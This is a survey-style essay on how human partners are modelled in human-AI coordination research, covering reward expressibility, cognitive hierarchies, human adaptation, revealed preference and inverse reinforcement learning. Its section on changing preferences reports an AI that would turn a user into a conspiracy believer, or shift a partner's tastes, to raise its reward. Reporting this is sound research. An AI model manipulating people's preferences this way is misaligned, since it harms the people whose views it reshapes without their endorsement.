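Some people do not mind which rule they follow as long as they follow it consistently. For example, a cook in a kitchen with two narrow passages might be happy to keep left or right, but want to do the same in both. Of her four policies, she would accept only left-left and right-right.

Abel and colleagues call this a *set of acceptable policies* and ask when a state-based reward can pick one out, so that every policy in the set earns more than every policy outside it. (In their stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for first place.) For the two passages, no reward can. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first passage, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second. The four policies earn

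left-left: l₁ + l₂  right-right: r₁ + r₂
left-right: l₁ + r₂  right-left: r₁ + l₂

The two rows have the same total, so the policies in the top row can't both earn more than both policies in the bottom row. Discounting doesn't change this result, because it only multiplies l₂ and r₂ by a constant. The argument assumes that the state in the second passage contains no information about which side she took in the first.

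Abel and colleagues prove their result with a similar pair of states. They also give the example of a walker on a grid who may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting some sets failed this test, and more failed as the policies within a set became less alike.

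This is consistent with Lemma 5.1, which deals with one policy at a time. "Always keep left" is a single policy, and a utility can produce it. Theorem 5.1 likewise covers a population in which half the people always keep left and half always keep right. The difficulty is in representing one person who would accept either rule. If her utility makes her indifferent between the sides in each passage separately, then under noisy rationality she picks a side afresh each time and breaks her own rule on half her trips.

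*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes these limits as applying to rewards that use the same states as the environment. Here too, a small addition to the state is enough. If the state also records which side the cook took first, a reward for taking the same side the second time expresses her preference exactly. She can then let the AI choose a side in the first passage and keep them both to that side in the second, which no memoryless partner in a pool could do.

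### Reasoning about the other player

Yu and colleagues suggest a different extension for future work, in which simulated people could differ in how far they think ahead about the other player. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) sort players by how many steps of reasoning they do. A step 0 player chooses at random. A step 1 player plays the best response to step 0 players. In general, a step k player assumes that everyone else does fewer than k steps, and plays the best response to a mixture of such players.

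The share of players who do k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A step k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below him, so he believes that the share of step h players is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [ f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1) ]  for h < k

At τ = 1.5, about 22% of players choose at random, 33% do one step of reasoning, 25% do two, and the remaining 19% do more. A player who does two steps therefore believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% do one step.

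Camerer and colleagues illustrate the model with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Random players average 50. A step 1 player picks two-thirds of that, about 33. A step 2 player expects 40% of the others to be random players and 60% to be step 1 players, which gives an average of 40, and so picks about 27. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero, but in experiments the average is usually between 20 and 35.

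Camerer and colleagues also estimated τ separately for 60 other games. The median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose value. The depth of reasoning also varies with the players, and in the number game τ was 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists.

In the reduced kitchen, a step 1 cook expects 10 points from onions and 7.5 from tomatoes, so she chooses onions. A step 2 cook expects the other player to use onions 80% of the time and chooses them too, as do cooks at every higher step. The only tomato cooks are half of the random players, about 11% of the population. The hierarchy therefore doesn't replace hidden utilities as a source of tomato cooks. It adds partners HSP leaves out, who want the same thing but expect different behaviour from the AI.

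The model does not describe how people change their expectations. People played each of the 60 games only once, without feedback, and *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a follow-up paper, presents the model as predicting one-shot play and the starting point in repeated games. When the same group repeats the number game, its average guess moves close to zero, and a depth of 1.5 no longer fits.

In a long game such as Overcooked, a step 2 cook who thinks that her partner is either random or at step 1 also has reason to watch what the partner does and work out which. Her best response then depends on the history, which brings back the large state space. Camerer and colleagues leave games of this kind to later work, but they mention unpublished estimates of τ below 1 for games in which one player has to draw conclusions from another's move. They suggest that the extra inference uses up working memory.

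### How far do people adapt to artificial partners?

Nikolaidis and colleagues measured this directly with their table-carrying task. In the task's scenario, the robot sees the door better when facing forwards, so one way of carrying the table is better. They nudged participants towards the worse way by making it look closer, and kept only those who initially preferred it. The task ran online with buttons and video clips, and the table turned only if the person and the robot chose the same direction. The analysis covers 69 people, who each worked with one version of the robot.

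One version, the "mutually adaptive" robot, started with the better way and estimated the person's *adaptability*, the probability that they would switch to the robot's strategy. If the person kept resisting, the robot followed their strategy instead. Another version swapped roles with the person to learn their preference and then planned its actions around it. The mutually adaptive robot got 57% of participants to change to the better way, compared with 26% for the robot that learned their preference.

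A robot that learns a preference and plans around it treats the person much as a hidden-utility model does. But most people in the other group did not have a fixed preference, and gave theirs up when the robot held out for something better. The percentages describe people who began by disagreeing with the robot in a short, low-stakes task, so they don't measure how often people adapt in general. They show that adaptation depends on the partner. A third version of the robot never gave in, and everyone adapted to it because the table would not move otherwise. Those participants trusted their robot less than did the people who worked with the mutually adaptive one.

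The experiments also suggest how much memory a model of people needs. In a pilot with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people respond only to the previous step. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot got stuck because each switched to the other's strategy at the same time. When the person then went back to the original strategy, the robot counted this as adapting, because the robot had just used that strategy itself. With three steps of memory, the robot could recognise that the person was stubborn.

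Some people seem to be more adaptable than others. In a follow-up with 58 participants, those who had refused to adapt in the table task were also less likely to give way to a robot in a corridor. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected stubborn participants to trust the robot more over repeated trials and therefore adapt more, but an experiment with 43 people did not support this.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) provides newer evidence on learning over repeated games. People played several games of Overcooked in a row with an AI. The team's score stayed roughly flat, but people delivered a growing share of the soups. The AI could do most of the work alone, which probably hid their improvement. Pairs of humans, who had to develop a joint strategy from nothing, raised their scores over time. A partner model fitted to someone's first game with the AI would therefore underestimate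 how many soups that person delivers later, and the error would not show up in the team's score.

Many studies of cooperation leave partners little time to adapt. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 participants played a single game of 200 steps with each of six agents and rated, among other things, whether the agent had adapted to them. *CooT* (2025) allowed more time, with 36 people playing eight rounds in a row with each agent. Half of them preferred the CooT agent, which uses records of earlier play to adjust to its partner. Participants often remarked that it coordinated better as the rounds went on, but they were also practising, so their remarks don't show whether the agent or the participants had changed.

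*NestRL* (2026) trains agents for mutual adaptation. It stacks them in levels, somewhat like a cognitive hierarchy. Higher-level agents come to take the initiative or probe, while lower-level agents wait and follow. In its user study, 25 people played ten games with each agent.

Human adaptation also makes it harder to judge an agent by its score, because a rigid agent can do well when people work around it to get a high score. Yu and colleagues therefore counted specific events, such as ingredients placed in the wrong pot, as well as points.

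### A partner who switches mid-game

Even an AI that has identified its partner's type correctly may have to revise that judgement if the partner adapts. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built an agent called TALENTS to do this. They recorded many games between simulated players, trained a network to summarise each player's recent behaviour, and grouped the summaries into clusters, each representing one type of partner. The agent learned a response to each type. With a new partner, it keeps a weight for every type, raises the weights of the types that predicted the partner's last action well, and responds to the type with the highest weight.

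If the agent only multiplied each partner type's weight by the probability that this type would make the observed choice, early evidence would accumulate. Suppose there are two types, a tomato cook who takes a tomato 80% of the time and an onion cook who takes a tomato 20% of the time (invented numbers). After 20 tomatoes in a row, the weights favour the tomato cook by 4²⁰, about a trillion to one. If the partner then switches to onions, the agent needs to see 20 onions to return to even odds.

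TALENTS avoids this with a method called *fixed share*. After each update, it takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among all the types. With a fraction of 2%, the onion cook's weight in this example never falls below 1%, and it becomes the largest after only three onions. However, the agent never becomes fully certain about a partner who stays the same.

Li and colleagues tested this by switching the partner's policy halfway through the game. Without fixed share, the agent kept its belief about the original partner, and its reward dropped in the second half. But both policies came from simulated players with fixed preferences, and the switch happened regardless of what the agent did. The test therefore shows that the agent can notice a change, but it doesn't show whether the agent can cope with a partner who is adjusting to it at the same time.

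In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored higher than two other agents, one of them trained simply as a best response to a pool of partners. Li and colleagues did not test the version without fixed share on people, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from tracking changes. With simulated partners, TALENTS scored higher than the simple best response in three kitchens but lower in a fourth with a rigid division of labour, at 28 points against 70. Games in the human study lasted four minutes, or 2,400 steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the same agent, reports that many earlier Overcooked studies used 400 or 600 steps and that the longer games were meant partly to compare how well teams adapt within a game.

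### Preferences that the AI can change

All the adaptation described so far is compatible with a person who wants the same thing throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI does. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The person judges events by a reward function R_θ, and the rule

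T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind after the AI takes action a. The AI's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges them.

We could use the standard repair again to predict behaviour, this time by making θ part of the state. The utility is then a fixed function of the larger state, and a version of the lemma applies. Nobody can observe θ directly, but that is a practical difficulty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that even with the larger state, somebody has to decide which state of mind counts if the AI is supposed to give people what they want.

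In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values seeing the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction, measured by his preferences at each moment, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that always goes by his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he was a believer to begin with, it will pull him back whenever he starts to doubt.

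They compare eight such objectives and find fault with all of them. Some reward the AI for influencing people in ways they might not endorse, and others are so cautious that the AI may often do nothing. One cautious objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

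In a hidden-utility game, the AI's reward doesn't include the partner's preferences, either before or after they change. If the AI could turn a tomato lover into an onion lover in the reduced kitchen, it would earn 5 more points a round, whether or not the cook minded. Training against frozen partners limits this, although it was not designed to. No partner in the pool ever changes what it wants, so the AI gets no practice in changing preferences. It also gets no practice in leading a willing partner to a better recipe. Adding partners who can be led would teach it to lead, but if their preferences could also shift, it would learn to shift them whenever that raised the score.

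## Do people act on a utility function, and can that be tested?

All the partners described so far have a utility, even if it depends on the history of play or shifts during the game. Yu and colleagues offer little argument that real people have one. They say that many popular models assume hidden utilities, citing four works. Only one of these compares such a utility with people's actual choices, and another argues against using utility functions at all in high-stakes AI.

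### Where the assumption comes from

The comparison with people's choices comes from security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker picks one target to hit. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, collected 11,102 games from 547 people who played the attacker. Most games had eight targets and three guards. For each target, the players saw a reward R for hitting it unguarded, a penalty P for hitting it guarded, and the probability x that it had a guard. An attacker who maximises expected value would score each target as

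xP + (1 − x)R

Nguyen and colleagues replaced this with a subjective utility, a simple weighted sum:

w₁x + w₂R + w₃P

They combined it with noisy rationality and estimated the weights from 33 people's choices as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. The two formulas can give very different results, as with these two invented targets.

| | Chance of a guard | Reward | Penalty | Expected value | Subjective utility |
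|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target A** | 50% | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | −1.38 |
| **Target B** | 10% | 4 | −5 | 3.1 | −0.26 |

If people respond to expected value, with the amount of noise found in earlier experiments, 74% of them should attack A. If they respond to the subjective utility, 75% should attack B, because the high chance of meeting a guard puts them off A.

Nguyen and colleagues then took 100 other sets of payoffs and checked whether each model's predictions were statistically compatible with what people did. The subjective utility passed in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for expected value. They fitted one set of weights to the whole population because they had too little data on each person. The result therefore shows that a group's choices can follow something other than the stated payoffs, but not that any individual has a stable utility. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the formula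 may work because people use simple rules of thumb. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that the model predicts better when combined with prospect theory, in which people give probabilities uneven weight.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the utility is a fixed parameter only the human can see. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then it makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would infer from this that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

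Her best policy therefore depends on what the robot will conclude. In a longer game, it depends on what the robot already believes, which depends on the history of play. Lemma 5.1 applies to her only if the state includes the robot's beliefs.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) also start from a reward function but add a *planner*, the procedure by which a person turns the reward into behaviour. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She wanted to finish on time but planned badly. Their experiments use simulated people with known rewards, so they do not test whether real people have such rewards.

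*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues against utility functions. It concerns what an AI should pursue when it makes decisions about human lives, such as how to share out scarce medical care. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles for comparing populations that together imply a cycle, in which each population is better than the next and the last is better than the first. No complete ranking can satisfy every principle in such a set. Eckersley recommends that AI systems making these decisions stay uncertain about some comparisons. He also proves that if the cycle has n steps, at least one of the principles must have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated.

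If anything, Eckersley's remarks about people count against hidden utilities. He suggests that someone who can't choose between two options may be torn between aims that can't be traded off. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives every option a number, so either one option is better or the two are tied. A small improvement to one option can distinguish being torn from being indifferent. A cook who is indifferent between two kitchens will choose the first if it offers one extra point, but a cook who is torn may hesitate as much as before.

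### Summaries of choices or states of mind

Economists have long disagreed about what a utility function describes. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) distinguishes two positions. Behaviourists treat preferences and beliefs as only a convenient way to describe behaviour, in which people choose "as if" they maximised a utility. Mentalists think preferences and beliefs are real states of mind, as real as electrons, even though neither can be seen directly.

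The difference between mentalism and behaviourism matters even if two theories fit all the choices observed so far. One cook may use tomatoes because she likes them, and another because she thinks they score more. On the strict behaviourist view, which Dietrich and List attribute to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. A mentalist can look for other evidence, such as what the cooks say when asked, and has a reason to expect that only the second cook will switch to onions once she learns that onions score more. A behaviourist could record that switch afterwards, but would need a richer description of behaviour to predict it.

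Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. They argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, just as archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived. But they reject what they call the "maximization dogma", the requirement that every theory of choice describe people as maximising something. One alternative is satisficing, proposed by Herbert Simon, in which people take the first option that is good enough. A satisficing cook has real desires and beliefs, but the ingredient she picks may depend on which crate she passes first. On either view of what a utility is, then, whether people maximise is a question for experiments.

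### A pair of choices that no utility can explain

The standard experimental test is *revealed preference*. A person who chooses A when B was available reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. These comparisons can form a chain, from A to B to C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is a consistency condition which requires that if a chain leads from A to B, she never chooses B when she could have had A with some of her budget left over.

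Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied this to generosity. Each participant divided tokens with a stranger, and a token's value in points depended on who received it. Here are two of their budgets with invented choices that break the rule.

| | Points per token kept | Points per token given | Tokens kept | Points for her | Points for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
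| **Giving is expensive** | 3 | 1 | 4 of 40 | 12 | 36 |
| **Giving is cheap** | 1 | 3 | 36 of 40 | 36 | 12 |

When giving was expensive, she could have kept 12 tokens, for 36 points to herself and 28 to the stranger. That beats her other choice of 36 and 12. When giving was cheap, she could again have kept 12 tokens, for 12 points to herself and 84 to the stranger, which beats 12 and 36. If U is her utility, her choices imply

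U(12, 36) ≥ U(36, 28) > U(36, 12) ≥ U(12, 84) > U(12, 36)

so U(12, 36) would have to be greater than itself. No utility that rises with both people's points can produce this pair of choices. The condition about rising is essential, because a utility of zero everywhere would fit these choices as easily as it fits any policy in Lemma 5.1.

Andreoni and Miller gave 8 or 11 budgets to each of 176 students from economics courses. Only 18 students broke any of the consistency rules, and most of them would have passed with a tiny change to one choice. Three had serious violations. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random failed it with 8 budgets, and 95% failed with 11. The students also differed from each other, with about 23% keeping everything, 14% always splitting the points equally, and 6% giving the tokens to whoever would get more points from them.

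So people can act consistently on a utility function that includes someone else's gains. But the students made all their choices in one session, and the stranger could not respond. Andreoni and Miller chose this simple setting deliberately. They note that anonymity, the framing of the decision and the sex of the other player can all change what people do, and they leave it to later work to find out whether preferences shift systematically with these factors.

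Other experiments they review found far less consistency. When people chose among eight goods, Sippel found inconsistent choices in 95% of participants and Mattei in 30–50%. Andreoni and Miller also found that 23% of the people they tested for jealousy or spite did not always prefer more points for both. Some people would give up their own money to reduce someone else's. Utilities like these need a different test from the one above.

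### When errors can explain everything

One odd choice in a game as busy as Overcooked is not enough to reject a utility function. Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but a model that puts too few limits on those mistakes can fit any behaviour. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves this for models in which each player adds a random error to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. If the errors for different actions can follow different distributions, the model can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, given a suitable choice of distributions.

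Suppose a cook in the reduced kitchen faces an AI that picks ingredients at random. She can expect 10 points from onions and 7.5 from tomatoes, yet she cooks tomatoes 80% of the time. We can explain this without assuming she likes tomatoes. Let the error for onions be zero, and let the error for tomatoes be +3 with probability 0.8 and −12 with probability 0.2, which also averages zero. Tomatoes then seem worth 10.5 points 80% of the time, and she chooses them.

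A good fit in one game is not evidence for quantal response unless the theory restricts the errors. Nguyen and colleagues cite the paper as support for quantal response, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's main result.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by requiring that a better action is always more likely than a worse one, and that an action becomes more likely when its value rises. The usual exponential rule satisfies both requirements. Under these requirements, a cook who cares only about points cannot choose tomatoes 80% of the time when onions are worth more. Haile and colleagues also discuss ways to make the theory testable, such as requiring the errors to follow the same distribution in different games.

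This reply is much weaker when the utility is hidden. Even if we restrict the errors, we can explain the cook's behaviour by assuming she likes tomatoes. We can fit any behaviour in one game by varying the errors with the utility fixed, as Haile and colleagues do, or by varying the utility with the form of the errors fixed, as in Lemma 5.1. To test the model, we have to use a utility inferred from one situation to predict behaviour in another.

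### What has to stay the same

One possibility is to keep the utility the same across *partners*. Suppose the cook knows how each of three AIs plays. One always cooks onions, one always cooks tomatoes, and one picks at random with equal probability. Let her utility depend in any way on the two ingredients used, and let p be the probability that she cooks tomatoes. Noisy rationality gives

log( p / (1 − p) ) = (average utility of tomatoes − average utility of onions) / α

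With the random AI, each average is halfway between its values for the other two AIs, so the left-hand side must be halfway too. If she cooks tomatoes 20% of the time with the onion AI and 80% with the tomato AI, the logarithms are −1.39 and 1.39. Halfway between them is zero, so she must cook tomatoes 50% of the time with the random AI. If she instead cooks them 80% of the time with the random AI, no fixed utility over the two ingredients can explain her behaviour at any fixed level of noise.

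A defender could still say that she misjudged the random AI. An experiment would therefore have to measure her expectations as well, or let her watch each AI long enough to learn how it plays.

The utility could also stay the same across *layouts*. A cook who walks to a distant crate for tomatoes should still choose tomatoes when they are as close as the onions and nothing else has changed. If she switches to onions, a simple liking for tomatoes can't explain both choices.

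Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence on this kind of transfer. When they re-estimated the weights with 24 targets instead of 8, the weights on guards and rewards grew by roughly half, while the weight on penalties more than doubled. Less noise would have increased all the weights in the same proportion, so noise alone can't explain the change. The old weights were still useful, since a defender using them did significantly better in 8 of 22 games, and worse in 3, than one using a rival method that doesn't model the attacker's choices. With the new weights, the defender did better in 11 games and worse in 1.

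Yu and colleagues could not test whether people's preferences in one kitchen predicted what they did in another, because they divided their 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each kitchen.

The utility could also stay the same over time. Shah and colleagues give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but sometimes take the $100 on day 30. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model such people by dividing a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 0.2, the $100 is initially worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, so the person plans to wait. On day 30, they are worth 100 and 91.7, so the person takes the $100.

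The ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks both payments by the same proportion for each day of delay. Çelikok and colleagues regard these people as rational by their own standards, although they may regret the choice later. A utility that changes from day to day could also fit their choices, but the model would then lose the restriction that made it testable.

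### Preferences made up on the spot

Some critics doubt that people have a utility that is stable across situations. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the answer. His main evidence is *preference reversal*. When offered a likely small win or an unlikely large one, many people choose the likely win but put a higher price on the unlikely one.

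Suppose a woman chooses a likely win over an unlikely one, but would sell the likely win for $4 and wants at least $6 for the unlikely one. She prefers the likely win to the unlikely one, the unlikely one to $5, and $5 to the likely win. These preferences are circular, so no single utility function can represent them.

Defenders reply that people discover what they want through practice, so reversals should become rarer as choices become familiar. This may be true of experienced cooks, but most of Yu and colleagues' volunteers were new to the game. Andreoni and Miller's results are not decisive either, because a student could pass every test by making up a rule at the start of the session, such as splitting the points equally, and following it for an hour. Repeating the test a week later with a different partner would be more informative.

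### Acting on a commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that it is too much to expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's choices, interests and welfare all at once. He distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. You act from sympathy if someone else's suffering upsets you and helping them also makes you feel better. You act from commitment if you help because you think it right, although another choice would leave you better off.

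A defender of the utility-function view can include commitments in the utility. For example, a cook who enjoys serving may have promised to leave it to her partner. A weight of −10 on delivering a soup, one of the values used in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), would reproduce her behaviour. This works on the "as if" reading, but the weight no longer represents what she enjoys. Unless the state records the promise, a model with this weight will also wrongly predict that she still avoids serving after her partner releases her from the promise.

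### Reasoning as a team

In the reduced kitchen, the players score 20 points if both cook onions and 15 if both cook tomatoes. This is a *Hi-Lo* game, in which two players want the same thing and one way of matching is clearly better. Almost anyone can see that both should cook onions, but this is hard to derive from the players' individual utilities.

If a cook expects her partner to use onions with probability q, she earns 20q on average from onions and 15(1 − q) from tomatoes, so she should use onions if q is more than 3/7. Her partner has the same problem, so each cook's best choice depends on the other's, and their utilities do not determine what either should expect the other to do. Altruism does not solve this, because adding the partner's points to her own doubles every payoff and leaves both the onion and the tomato equilibrium in place.

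Robert Sugden, in *Thinking as a Team* (1993), and Michael Bacharach, in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), propose that people can reason as members of a team. Each cook asks what the two of them should do, sees that using onions is the best joint plan, and does her part. A hidden liking for onions would produce the same behaviour in this kitchen. But if the scores changed to 20 for tomatoes and 15 for onions, two team reasoners would switch to tomatoes, while two cooks with a strong liking for onions would not.

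Defenders of individual utilities can answer with the cognitive hierarchy, in which everyone above step 0 also cooks onions. To separate the two explanations, suppose there are two identical crates of onions and one of tomatoes. The cooks can't communicate, and they score 20 if they use the same onion crate, 15 if they both use tomatoes, and nothing otherwise. A step 1 player, who thinks her partner chooses at random, expects 20/3 (about 6.7) points from either onion crate and 15/3 = 5 from tomatoes, so she takes onions. Team reasoners see that if both go for onions, they will pick the same crate only half the time and average 10 points, so they choose tomatoes and get 15.

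Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared the two theories in two experiments. They found support for team reasoning in one and for the cognitive hierarchy in the other, and concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context. If so, knowing a partner's utility would not be enough to predict their play, even in a game this small.

### Values that preferences leave out

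In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that preferences leave out much of what people value, including the reasons behind a choice, and that a single utility can't represent values with no common scale. They also deny that a rational person has to maximise expected utility. They would have an AI follow standards instead of satisfying preferences. These standards would suit the AI's social role, such as assistant, and be ones that the people affected could agree on.

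Much of this argument concerns what an AI should aim for, and a defender of hidden-utility games can accept that part, because these games use the utility only to simulate the AI's partner. But the argument about reasons still applies. Someone who avoids onions because of an allergy and someone who merely dislikes them may play the same way until the score depends on onions, and then perhaps only the second will start using them.

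### When a goal can be a reward

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the assumption, the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rely on it to build test partners for Overcooked. They assume that reward functions can describe the partners an agent will meet, and they build each function from the game's score and a limited number of weighted events. Limiting the events excludes unusual behaviour, and including the score discourages partners from sabotaging the game. These restrictions make the partners practical to generate, but they are not derived from evidence about human preferences.

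In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from a person's preferences over possible courses of events, including gambles between them. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two options, must not have circular preferences, must not change her preference between two options when the same alternative is mixed into both, and must not treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Someone who is torn between options fails the first condition, and someone with a preference reversal fails the second.

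The remaining condition concerns time. Take any event t and any two continuations A and B. There must be a discount factor γ, which may depend on t, that makes the person indifferent between these two gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B alone
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A alone

If a reward function describes her preferences, t adds the same amount to both gambles and otherwise only discounts what follows, so the two gambles are worth the same.

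The cook who wants to pass on the same side in both passages fails this condition. Let t be keeping left in the first passage, A keeping left in the second, and B keeping right in the second. She doesn't mind which side she takes if there is only one passage, so A alone and B alone are equally good to her. But she prefers t followed by A to t followed by B, so she prefers the first gamble whatever γ is. Here too, the problem disappears if the state records which side she took first.

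## Does behaviour reveal the utility of a partner who chooses well?

Suppose a cook does have a fixed utility and acts on it. We might want to know that utility to predict how she will play in a new kitchen or beside a different AI. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from her play. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two uses for the method: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

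Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties in inferring a reward from behaviour. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and the observer also needs a model of how a reward turns into behaviour. To set aside the second difficulty for now, suppose we know that the cook is noisily rational, we know her noise α and discount factor γ, and we have watched her long enough to know her policy exactly.

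### What perfect observation leaves open

It helps to begin with a player who makes no mistakes at all. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, adapt Ng and Russell's condition to two players. If the AI's policy is fixed and the reward R depends only on the state, the person's policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0  for every action b

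P_π and P_b hold the probabilities of the next state if the person follows π or takes action b. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows π. So the condition means she can't gain by taking action b once and then going back to π.

This condition is weak because a reward of zero satisfies it, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it. A cook who always takes tomatoes might value them 0.01 points more than onions, or 100 points more.

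Perfect play also creates a statistical problem. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a player who has two actions. If a perfectly rational cook never takes an onion, tomatoes must be at least as good as onions. If she takes an onion once in a million games, the two must be exactly equal, because she would never choose the worse one. These cases allow very different utilities, but no realistic amount of observation can distinguish them.

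Noise removes this jump and also lets us infer how strongly she prefers one thing to another. The 80/20 cook must value tomatoes more than onions by α ln 4, which is 1.39 at α = 1. Without knowing α, we could not tell a mild preference in a reliable cook from a strong preference in an erratic one.

Even if we know α, we can add any constant to her rewards, and we can freely choose V(s), the value of each state to her, in the general formula from the proof of Lemma 5.1. This freedom let us find a utility for every policy, but it also prevents us from identifying hers. Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the value of an action, which is the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next, because her choices reveal only that sum.

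For example, suppose a cook with empty hands takes a tomato 80% of the time and an onion otherwise, and always puts it in the pot on the next step. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, she may value only picking up a tomato, at 1.39, or only putting a tomato in the pot, at 1.40, which is worth 1.39 one step earlier. The two utilities produce the same play in this kitchen.

Some methods settle such cases by convention. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular approach, in effect treats V as constant and so assumes that the person does not look ahead. Under that assumption, our cook would appear to enjoy picking up tomatoes. Belomestny and colleagues select one reward by least squares and prove how accurately an observer can estimate it from limited data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on prior assumptions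 about the reward's sparsity and rank. But choosing the utility with fewer non-zero rewards would not help with our cook, because each of the two candidates rewards a single event.

### Liking tomatoes or liking to differ

The presence of another player creates a second ambiguity, even in a one-step game, where V has no effect. In the reduced kitchen, suppose the AI always brings onions and the person picks tomatoes 80% of the time, again with α = 1. She may like tomatoes and value using them at ln 4, or she may like to differ from her partner and value using the other ingredient at ln 4. As long as the AI keeps bringing onions, both preferences favour tomatoes, so her choices can't show which one she has.

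| | She likes tomatoes | She likes to differ |
|---|---|---|
| **AI brings onions** | 80% tomatoes | 80% tomatoes |
| **AI brings tomatoes** | 80% tomatoes | 20% tomatoes |

The AI needs to know whether she likes tomatoes or likes to differ from it. It now scores 20 points in the 20% of rounds when she uses onions, or 4 points a round on average. If she likes tomatoes, it should switch to them and average 15 × 0.8 = 12 points. If she likes to differ, switching would reduce its average to 15 × 0.2 = 3. In that case, it would do best to use each ingredient about half the time, which would average nearly 9 points if she knows the proportions. Playing more rounds with onions would not help the AI choose between these plans.

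Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this problem can be unavoidable. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy, a noisily rational follower responds, and the leader tries to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy. In some of these games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy, whichever policy that is, can't guarantee a nearly optimal choice with probability above one half. The loss stays above a fixed amount however long the leader watches.

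### The stag hunt

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the same problem when neither player's reward is known. Its *feasible reward set* contains every combination of rewards for which the observed policies are an equilibrium. The paper illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In the version used here, each hunter gets 3 points if both choose the stag, 1 if both choose the hare, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria.

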